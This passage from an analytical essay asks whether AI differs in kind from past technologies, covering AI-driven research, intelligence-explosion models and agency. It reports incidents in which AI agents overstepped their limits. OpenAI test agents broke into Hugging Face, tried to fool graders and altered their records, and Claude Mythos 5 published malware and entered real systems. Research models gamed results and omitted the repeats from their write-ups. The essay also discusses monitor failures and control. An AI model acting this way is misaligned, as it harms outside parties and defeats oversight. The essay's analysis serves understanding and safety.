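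Fenoglio's point about responsibility also limits the claim that a thinking machine could work in any activity. Part of an engineer's job is to sign the design of a bridge and answer for it if it falls down. A model may do all the calculations and reasoning, but it cannot currently hold a job like this because nobody can fine it or take away its licence. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the standing to be held responsible.

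The ELIZA effect is also a small piece of evidence for a difference in kind. A machine that imitates conversation can influence people by seeming to understand them, which engines and motors never did. People have always responded to fictional characters, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit, but unlike those characters, chatbots reply. This difference does not depend on AGI, because ELIZA had this effect in 1966 with a short list of rules.

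## Technology that does research, including research on itself

Good expected his machine to be important mainly because it would invent things. People have built tools to help them invent for centuries, but a machine that does the research itself may be new.

### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use three old inventions to explain how a technology can raise productivity. Light bulbs raised output per hour as people bought them, but stopped adding to growth once everyone had them. The dynamo, which generates electricity, is a general-purpose technology, so it kept improving and its users kept finding new things to do with it. The microscope is an invention of a method of invention, meaning a tool that makes research more productive.

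To use made-up numbers, suppose output per hour grows by 2% a year. A light bulb might add 10% to it over a decade and nothing after that. A microscope might speed up research just enough to raise growth from 2% to 2.2%. The microscope would take nearly fifty years to catch up with the light bulb, but its lead would then keep growing for as long as the extra discoveries kept coming.

*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a 2026 follow-up by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, argues that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. The evidence that it is a dynamo is fairly good. About 17% of American firms used some form of AI in March 2026, and the share was much higher among large firms. Programmers have built legal assistants, robot controllers and coding agents on top of the basic models. The technology also keeps getting cheaper. A graphics chip that cost $299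 in 2024 did about fifty times as much calculation as one that cost $349 in 2007, and until 2024 the cost of training a model of a given size halved roughly every eight months.

There is less evidence that generative AI is like the microscope, a tool that helps researchers make discoveries. Baily and colleagues describe four ways it could help. It can fill in the damaged parts of a telescope image, find patterns in huge collections of text, simulate a patient or a material to reduce laboratory work, and draft grant applications, though they admit that checking the draft may take up any time saved. In Anthropic's records of millions of conversations with its model Claude, scientists appear nearly as often as programmers, relative to their numbers. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research when talking to investors, though a company can easily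 do so without having benefited from AI. Patents on AI also rose, but the rise began in 2018, and these patents come from research into AI rather than research that AI made easier. Baily and colleagues call all this evidence "suggestive", which seems about right.

Even if AI is both a general-purpose technology and a research tool, it would not be the first. The computer was a general-purpose technology that also gave scientists weather models and modern statistics. Baily and colleagues warn that current growth may already include the benefits of earlier digital technology. If so, generative AI would have to help as much as those technologies did just to keep growth at its current rate.

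### When the tool takes over the researcher's part

A microscope lets a biologist see bacteria, but the biologist still decides what to examine, notices anything odd, thinks of an explanation and works out how to test it. Because the microscope complements the biologist, the pace of discovery still depends on how many biologists there are and how long they take to train. An AI that did the biologist's part of the work would be a substitute, and the supply of researchers would then depend on the supply of computing.

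In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI systems matched experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The paper's many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the subject from inside and have a stake in it.

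AI research is a special case because it produces better researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technologies have also contributed to their own development, since engineers use computer chips to design better chips. But that process still needed engineers, and a faster chip sped up only their calculations. If AI takes over more and more of the steps in AI research, each improvement speeds up more of the work, until no step has to wait for a person.

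This would be a difference in kind, because research would no longer depend on human researchers. Some of the change has already happened. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The size of the effects is still uncertain, because progress can slow down even when AI does the research without people.

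### A model of the feedback loop

Economists use a simple model to work out whether it would. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, for example how much a system can do with a given amount of computing, and let *R* be research effort:

*growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)*

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and lower if researchers partly repeat each other's work. β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 1, the same team makes progress half as fast once *A* has doubled.

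With a fixed team of people, progress therefore slows down. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. But suppose AI supplies the effort, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. In suitable units the model becomes:

*growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)*

As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller, although the software still gets better. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of quality takes 12 months.

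| λ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months |

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. After three doublings, the top and bottom rows are only about a year apart, so an outside observer might not notice which case they were seeing. The tenth doubling takes about three and a half months in the top row and six and a half years in the bottom row. Even the middle row grows exponentially, like a nuclear chain reaction just above its threshold, and the top row grows faster than exponentially.

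It is also impossible if taken literally. The doubling times in the top row shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into less than eight years, after which the software would be infinitely good, so the model must fail before then. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI, point out that the model puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough of them, software would improve without limit in five minutes, whereas in practice the researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The model also treats improving an AI as equivalent to running more copies of it, but even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would not have achieved much.

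### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three fields of AI by comparing the growth in published papers with the improvement in software. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and extend below 1. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. For instance, language models depend on an idea that came largely from computer vision, and a count of papers about language leaves out the research behind that idea.

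Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing takes roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so they give it two-thirds of the weight, which means research effort grew a little over threefold a year. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year. These rates give an *r* of roughly 0.95, slightly below the threshold of 1. OpenAI has also benefited from ideas from universities, and Ho and Whitfill think that counting academic research would probably raise the estimate.

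A bigger problem is that these estimates rest on the assumption that research effort rises in step with the number of AI researchers, even if they have no more computing for experiments. If computing stays fixed and has two-thirds of the weight, research effort grows only a third as fast as the number of researchers. All the estimates then fall by a factor of three, and even 1.9 becomes about 0.6.

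Chan and colleagues use the higher figures and treat computing as a separate obstacle. They calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way. The timing depends on much more than whether *r* exceeds 1. With β at 1 and a first doubling of twelve months, progress would take about two years to become ten times faster if λ is 1.9, and about seven if it is 1.2.

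So the same study can support explosive growth or growth that fades, depending on what one assumes about computing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a separate study of software research in general and also regards the evidence as inconclusive. It mentions a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth in the two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence. Nobody currently has grounds for much confidence about whether *r* is above or below 1.

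### What a bottleneck does to the pace

If half of a project's time cannot be shortened, then infinite speed in the other half only doubles the pace. Programmers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

*speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)*

Here *s* is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and *k* is how many times faster the rest becomes. If *s* is one half and the rest becomes ten times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast, and speeding up the rest further can't make it more than twice as fast. If *s* is a tenth, the same tenfold improvement makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and the limit is 10.

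Suppose a new drug takes six years of laboratory work and six years of trials on patients. If an AI finished the laboratory work overnight, the trials would still take six years. But this calculation covers only how long one drug takes. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so an AI that chose better candidates could triple the number of successful drugs without making any trial shorter.

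AI research depends on training runs, which can now take three months or more. If every generation of models needed a three-month run, there could be no more than four generations a year, however clever the researchers. Chan and colleagues mention some ways around this limit, such as improving one model repeatedly after its main training or making training more efficient, but they don't know how much these methods can achieve.

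Experiments need computing as well as time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well more thought can make up for less computing. In their baseline model, it can do so easily, and self-improvement could plausibly accelerate. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, more of one is almost no use without more of the other. Which model is better depends on whether experiments on small AI models reliably predict what will work on huge ones. Researchers already make some predictions of this kind, and better AI might make more of them.

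Between these cases, a bottleneck may allow a lot of progress before it takes hold. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post on an internet forum, works through a formula in which research labor can partly replace computing power. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster at most. That limit is a bottleneck in the economic sense, but it would still allow thirty years of progress in one year, which would feel like an explosion to most people.

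Physical bottlenecks also don't always make the world safer, because they can slow a defence more than a threat. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time.

### Limits that better design cannot remove

Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned self-improvement in their original essay, which surprised their critics. They have since explained in AI as Normal Technology that they don't expect it to produce superintelligence, because an AI that redesigned itself would still face external limits. AI companies already rely heavily on AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this reliance to grow gradually, without a particular moment when self-improvement begins.

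They also doubt that more research would bring proportionally more progress. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. If that holds for AI research, millions of automated researchers might produce a great deal of work on whatever was already popular.

The AI Futures Project accepts that research could become hidebound. It also accepts that automation will be gradual, but replies that gradual change can still be steep, as on Mount Everest, where each millimetre of slope is barely higher than the last. This seems correct. The fastest growth in the table above is perfectly smooth, so the absence of a sudden jump is little evidence of how steep the curve will become.

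The AI Futures Project has two replies about the outside limits. The first is that AI will learn more from less data. People have hundreds of millions of conversations with ChatGPT every day, and a system that learned efficiently might find out a lot about society from them without experimenting on anyone. The second is that a superintelligence could remove some obstacles itself, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

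The replies work better for some limits than others. People set a regulator's waiting list and can change it, whether or not an AI persuades them to. But doctors who want to know whether a treatment keeps a cancer away for five years generally have to wait five years or rely on an earlier sign that may mislead them. Conversations are also a weak substitute for a trial, because people who ask about a drug differ from people who don't. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that some limits will remain however much AI improves. But their argument depends on this being true of most of the limits that matter for AI research itself, which is much less clear because that research is mostly digital and few laws restrict it.

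### Proofs that nobody had found

Mathematics has almost none of these limits because it requires no laboratory, patients or permission. This makes it a good field for seeing what AI can do in research when it faces few constraints.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before. By the day after the models found their proof, there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

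On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read nonstop at one line a second. The Lean community certified it as correct the following day, after several independent checks. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November.

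Mathematicians have used computers in proofs since at least 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken worked out nearly two thousand cases of the four-colour theorem and had a computer check them. In 2026, AI found much of the argument itself, which is the work mathematicians are admired for. Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI to outdo trained people by a wide margin in only a few kinds of mental work, such as chess. Mathematical proof now looks like a strong candidate to be another, and it matters more than chess because other sciences depend on mathematics.

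People still made an important contribution. Bernhard Riemann posed the question in 1859, and generations of mathematicians agreed that it was worth answering and knew in advance what would count as an answer.

### Tests of AI doing AI research

AI research is less like this, and AI has done worse at it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen that technique, 3,000 hours each on an AI chip, without internet access, to beat a strong existing method.

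On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the improvement from the human technique. But its method slowed training, and Epoch credited it with 15% after correcting for that. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results, and Fable 5 wrote at the time that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

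Newer models whose training data probably described the human technique still could not match its score. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the technique from memory without mentioning its source. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an existing idea as well as thinking of new ones.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a more open task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 of AI use and the chips it needed for experiments. Members of the teams that had spent months on the same questions then graded the resulting papers as if for the conference. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

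The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help only with practical matters such as one software bug. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents were weaker in their judgement about research. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests that could not settle much, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats. One human grader complained that the agents had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work.

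Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, and the result fits their view of AI. But Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews and other materials for outsiders to judge, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when they gave it one of the questions. Better models have come out since.

Some of those appear in a test that the company Scale AI published on 2 December 2026. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results on 45 tasks from across AI research. Each task has a working baseline and a theoretical best score, and an agent is scored on the share of the gap between them that it closes. For example, an agent that raises the share of problems solved from a baseline of 11% to 74% has closed 71% of the gap to 100%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, while GPT-6 Astra,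 released about a month earlier, averaged 24.9%. Nobody knows what a good human would score, and the theoretical best may be out of reach on some tasks, so 29.7% does not mean that AI is 30% of the way to a human researcher. The most telling result is probably on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, where no model averaged above 6.2%. However, the agents had at most twelve hours on a powerful chip, which is not much for that kind of work.

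AI has done much better when the goal is a single number and it can make many attempts. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search in which a language model proposed ideas, a computer ran them, and the results guided the next proposals. Within ten rounds, the search had cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a small model in fewer steps, and Kirgis and colleagues list this among the cases where agents beat a human baseline. They also list a project in which Anthropic had nine AI agents work in parallel on the alignment problem of how a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one.

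AI is already speeding up parts of AI research, but the accelerating loop has not appeared. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wen (2026), finds that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. The studies do not yet establish "reliably accelerating self-improvement". Chan and colleagues also think the gains have not reached the threshold, although they believe the newest systems are getting close.

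### Why checkable fields moved first

A model can practise mathematics at enormous scale because a computer can check its work. Checking also helps after training, when a model is working on a problem that nobody has solved. A model that fails in 99.9% of its attempts can still solve such a problem fairly reliably if a perfect checker rejects the incorrect proofs, because 3,000 attempts give it about a 95% chance of finding at least one correct proof.

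If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the bad attempts, then out of 3,000 attempts it will accept about thirty bad answers along with, on average, three good ones. An accepted answer picked at random will be wrong about nine times in ten. A small error rate in checking therefore removes most of the benefit of making so many attempts.

AI research has a checker of this imperfect kind. A new training method's score varies by chance from one run to the next, and a better estimate takes more computing. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied agents that try to improve themselves by changing their own instructions, skills and memories and keeping whatever scores higher. The experiments covered seven methods and six models. The agents found some helpful changes, but their selection was no better than chance at telling these from harmful ones, so mistakes accumulated over the rounds.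 Two runs of the same method usually differed more than two different methods did. Ren concludes that recognising an improvement is often the hard part, which would also explain why Sol and Fable 5 could make useless techniques look good by running them again.

Even a perfect score would leave out much of research. No program can determine whether a question is worth six months of work, or whether a failed experiment means that the idea is wrong or only that the test was too small. Kirgis and colleagues found a hint that AI might learn to judge such things. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders found later. If its judgement is sound, developers could use it to train AI to do better research, much as they use Lean to train AI to do better mathematics. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer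 that rejected everything would also have been right.

It is also uncertain how much AI companies need that kind of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the frontier comes from open-ended research and how much from incremental work to raise well-defined scores. If it is mostly the latter, agents could speed up AI progress a great deal even if they couldn't write a decent conference paper.

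## Systems that choose their own actions

The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked on each question for six days without being told which experiment to run next. No microscope or electric motor has worked this way. Some people think this is the main difference between AI and earlier technology, because people are now making something that acts rather than a tool.

### The knife and the second species

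The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to a knife in a talk at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, while AI is a knife that can make that decision itself and also invent new knives. He also compared leaders who want AI to fight their wars to Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against the Picts and Scots. In the story, which Harari acknowledges is part myth, the mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over.

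The mercenaries are a much stronger comparison than the knife, because they had purposes of their own before anyone hired them. Harari thinks AI agents can acquire something similar, a will to survive, and he says that over four billion years everything that wanted to survive learned to lie. But evolution selects for survival, while developers train AI for other things, so the history of life is weak evidence about how AI will behave.

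Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives a more careful version, the "second species" argument. People control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. AI will become better than people at the same kinds of work. It will also pursue long-term, large-scale goals, because many training environments reward pursuing goals and goals learned on small tasks sometimes grow in scope. By default, those goals will conflict with what people want, because human wishes are complicated and developers have poor tools for shaping an AI's goals. Humanity might then be only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

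The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces this argument to two claims, that AGI would be like a more powerful second species and that this is scary, and calls the result "very far from airtight logic". AI Impacts lists some objections, including that calculators are better than people at arithmetic but don't dominate them, and that human dominance may come more from shared culture than from individual intelligence.

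### Five parts of agency

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers make it an agent by adding a loop in which the model writes what to do next, another program carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next step. "Agent" is a loose term, so it is easier to compare agents with older technology one ability at a time: holding a goal, planning, using tools, adjusting to obstacles, and taking their own situation into account.

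Machines have had goals for centuries. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the one set on its dial and switches the heating to close the gap, and James Watt's governor did much the same for the speed of a steam engine in 1788. Fire has no goal in this sense, because it spreads wherever there is fuel and air but doesn't return to any particular state after a disturbance. Machines with goals have also long been able to meet their targets while failing at their jobs. A thermostat next to a lamp, for example, measures the lamp's warmth and lets the rest of the room go cold. But it can only switch the heating, so it can't exploit this error by moving the lamp closer.

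Earlier programs could also plan. Chess programs compare long sequences of moves, and trading programs split a large order into small ones to avoid moving the price. In both cases, the designers decided in advance which kinds of moves the program could consider. An agent that plans in words can include any step it can describe.

Older machines used tools only in a limited sense. A thermostat operates one heater, and a trading program sends orders to an exchange. An AI agent can choose from many tools and write a new program when none of them fits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that this ability depends on the whole installation as well as the model, because a model can describe an action without having permission to carry it out. The incidents of 2026 complicate this point because the agents obtained access that nobody had given them.

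An autopilot adjusts to a crosswind by turning the aircraft into it. Fire does not adjust to obstacles, though it can appear to. Embers can cross a river and start a new fire on the far bank, but the wind would have carried them the same way without the river. Trading programs adjust to prices and therefore to one another, occasionally with strange results. On 6 May 2010 a program began selling about $4.1 billion of American stock futures at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The market plunged within minutes, until an automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the decline.

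The weakest precedents are for systems that infer what people intend to do with them. An autopilot can hand control back to the pilots when its sensors disagree, but it has no information about the pilots' intentions for it. The closest case is Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which the company sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Engineers had written the software to do that, whereas in 2026 AI agents worked out how somebody might be grading them without being programmed to.

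| | Goal | Planning | Tools | Adjusting to obstacles | Its own situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | None | None | None | None | None |
| Thermostat | One temperature | None | One heater | By a fixed rule | None |
| Autopilot | Course and height | Routes, in modern aircraft | The aircraft's controls | Wind and drift | Faulty sensors |
| Trading program | Set by its owner | Timing of orders | An exchange | Prices | Its own holdings |
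| Corporation | Yes, through people | Yes, through people | Yes, through people | Yes, through people | Yes, through people |
| AI agent in 2026 | Set in words | Open-ended but unreliable | Many, some of which it writes | Yes | Yes, with mistakes |

Corporations have every property in the table, but Harari points out that when one company buys another, human executives or shareholders make the decision. A sheepdog may be a better counterexample because it makes its own decisions. People bred it for a job, but it adjusts to the sheep and occasionally attacks one. So AI isn't strictly the first agent that people have shaped and put to work, though it is the first that could read about how people confine it.

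### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve secret data, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research.

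The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't give anyone access to the data. Within hours the agents had found another way to work out the answers. But their written reasoning and their actions both relied on the assumption that a grader would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had reached by a forbidden route. They set out to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

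The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, and the newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments. Others invented mailboxes, rules for vetoing each other's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, cryptographic signatures. Some ran experiments likely to end their own run, because the results would help the rest. One agent that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

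This counts against Harari's will to survive, at least for these agents. It also weakens the objection about culture, since the agents communicated and stored what they learned for later agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. Some of the teamwork has a more ordinary explanation, however. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and some agents may have taken messages from the others as instructions.

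The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it was out of scope, added "However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Agents occasionally acted on their scruples. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, on the grounds that it would manipulate a person. No agent alerted a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

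Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people. The agents worked hard to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain successful alterations, but these were small tests aimed at a grader they imagined. This is probably the least secure finding. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model was behind about 5% of the agents involved. It tended to side with whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded a later break-in at OpenAI itself and the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

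### Claude outside its tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was working alone and had been told that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. It published malicious software in a public library that programmers download from, 15 systems installed it, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted such statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It has since revised that view because of what happened when its researchers reran the model from various points in the record with stronger hints that everything was real.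 Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw the same evidence in isolation were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also diagnoses recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even if that could cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a different form of recklessness when it identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified the internet as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

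Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task, but it was judging its own products. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The faulty connection doesn't explain all the unauthorised actions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

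People had told every one of these systems to break into something, but the systems chose the means and sometimes the victim, so Harari's knife comparison is about half right. Ngo's premise about long-term, large-scale goals has less support, because these systems' goals lasted for hours or days and mostly concerned a test. The best evidence for it is that some OpenAI agents moved from solving their own task to helping what they called the "collective", a small example of a goal growing in scope.

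### Boilers, reactors and agents

In July 2026 the models' activity reached other companies' systems, but the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could at least still turn them off. Nothing physical got out, whereas a bursting boiler throws out steam and pieces of iron, a house fire spreads by heat and sparks, and Chernobyl released radioactive material.

Some of the worst accidents with earlier technologies happened because people disabled safeguards to complete a task. Engineers on nineteenth-century steamboats sometimes weighted down the safety valve to get more speed, and the operators at Chernobyl had blocked some of the reactor's automatic shutdown signals so that they could finish a test. Fire, steam and neutrons don't pursue tasks, so the person who disabled the safeguard was separate from the thing that escaped. In 2026, a single AI system pursued a task, worked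 on the safeguards and escaped.

A system that chooses its own actions changes the engineer's problem. Steam presses on every seam of a boiler and bursts the weakest, so anyone who knows the pressure can calculate how strong the plates must be. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, American engineers wrote standard rules for building boilers, and explosions became much rarer. The rules keep working because steam presses the same way whether or not a plate holds.

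When agents fail at one point, they try another. Early in July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to one of its internal systems. It paused some tests, fixed the flaw, replaced the system with a clean copy, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day new agents were leaving each other messages, and by 13 July they had administrator access again.

Large numbers also help agents, just as thousands of attempts help a model searching for a proof. If each agent has one chance in a thousand of noticing a gap in the defences, there is a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will find it. The real chance is lower if copies of one model share the same blind spots. An agent that finds the gap can tell all the others if it can post a message, so a defence that is good enough against one curious employee may be inadequate against a thousand agents.

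### Control without alignment

Alignment means getting an AI's goals to match what people want. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can stay in control of AI without any breakthrough, in alignment or elsewhere, and expect human work to consist increasingly of exercising that control. In passages quoted by the AI Futures Project, they argue that alignment looks unsolved partly because researchers aim unrealistically for a guarantee that some future superintelligence will share human values. If the aim is to make accidents less likely, they say, engineers already have plenty of methods. Engineers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use so that a person steps in only when necessary, and give it only the access its job requires, a rule known as least privilege.

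Kapoor and Narayanan think that relying on a model's own judgement can reduce safety. To judge whether a user means harm, the model would need a lot of private information about the user, which could then leak. They prefer defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and safer browsers, which protect people from fraudulent messages whether or not an AI wrote them. They don't oppose alignment, and they credit it with making chatbots less harmful.

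Alexander agrees that control is useful early on, while AI is about as capable as people, because it buys time. He grants that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and had little agency. For stronger AI, he borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password is enough against anyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. Alexander's point is that in ordinary computer security, you can assume you know which parts of your system to trust, such as a spam filter. Intelligence agencies can't assume that about their own staff, so they care about loyalty as well as security controls.

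The incidents support Kapoor and Narayanan on how these systems got out. The causes included a faulty connection, passwords exposed on the internet and a shared internal system that was never designed to keep its users apart. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three it studied in depth. The testers had deliberately left such filters off. At Hugging Face the attack faded after many agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons nobody has established, and it ended when the company cut off the rest. Some of those agents noticed that they had lost access and waited, which made them easier to stop than an intelligence service such as Mossad would have been.

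The evidence on monitoring favours Alexander. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because its reasoning led them to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. But people cannot read thousands of transcripts that are often millions of words long, so AI has to do much of the monitoring, as it did for Wijk and colleagues, and people have to trust that AI. Control without any alignment therefore looks impossible at this scale, and this problem arose long before superintelligence.

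Better training has helped, but control is still needed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so 30% may exaggerate the danger. If a monitor caught 99% of such actions, a harmful action would succeed in only about three runs in a thousand. That estimate holds only if the model and the monitor fail independently, and in the Mythos 5 case the same bad reasoning caused both to fail.

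Kapoor and Narayanan are mostly right that ordinary safeguards would have been enough for the systems of 2026, but two of the companies best able to apply them did not. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the view of AI as a mere tool is deeply wrong, but that Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be correct anyway, because good defences matter even more if AI is abnormal. One of the Hugging Face investigators, in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That depends on how capable the next systems are, which is where Alexander disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan.

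### Whether the combination is new

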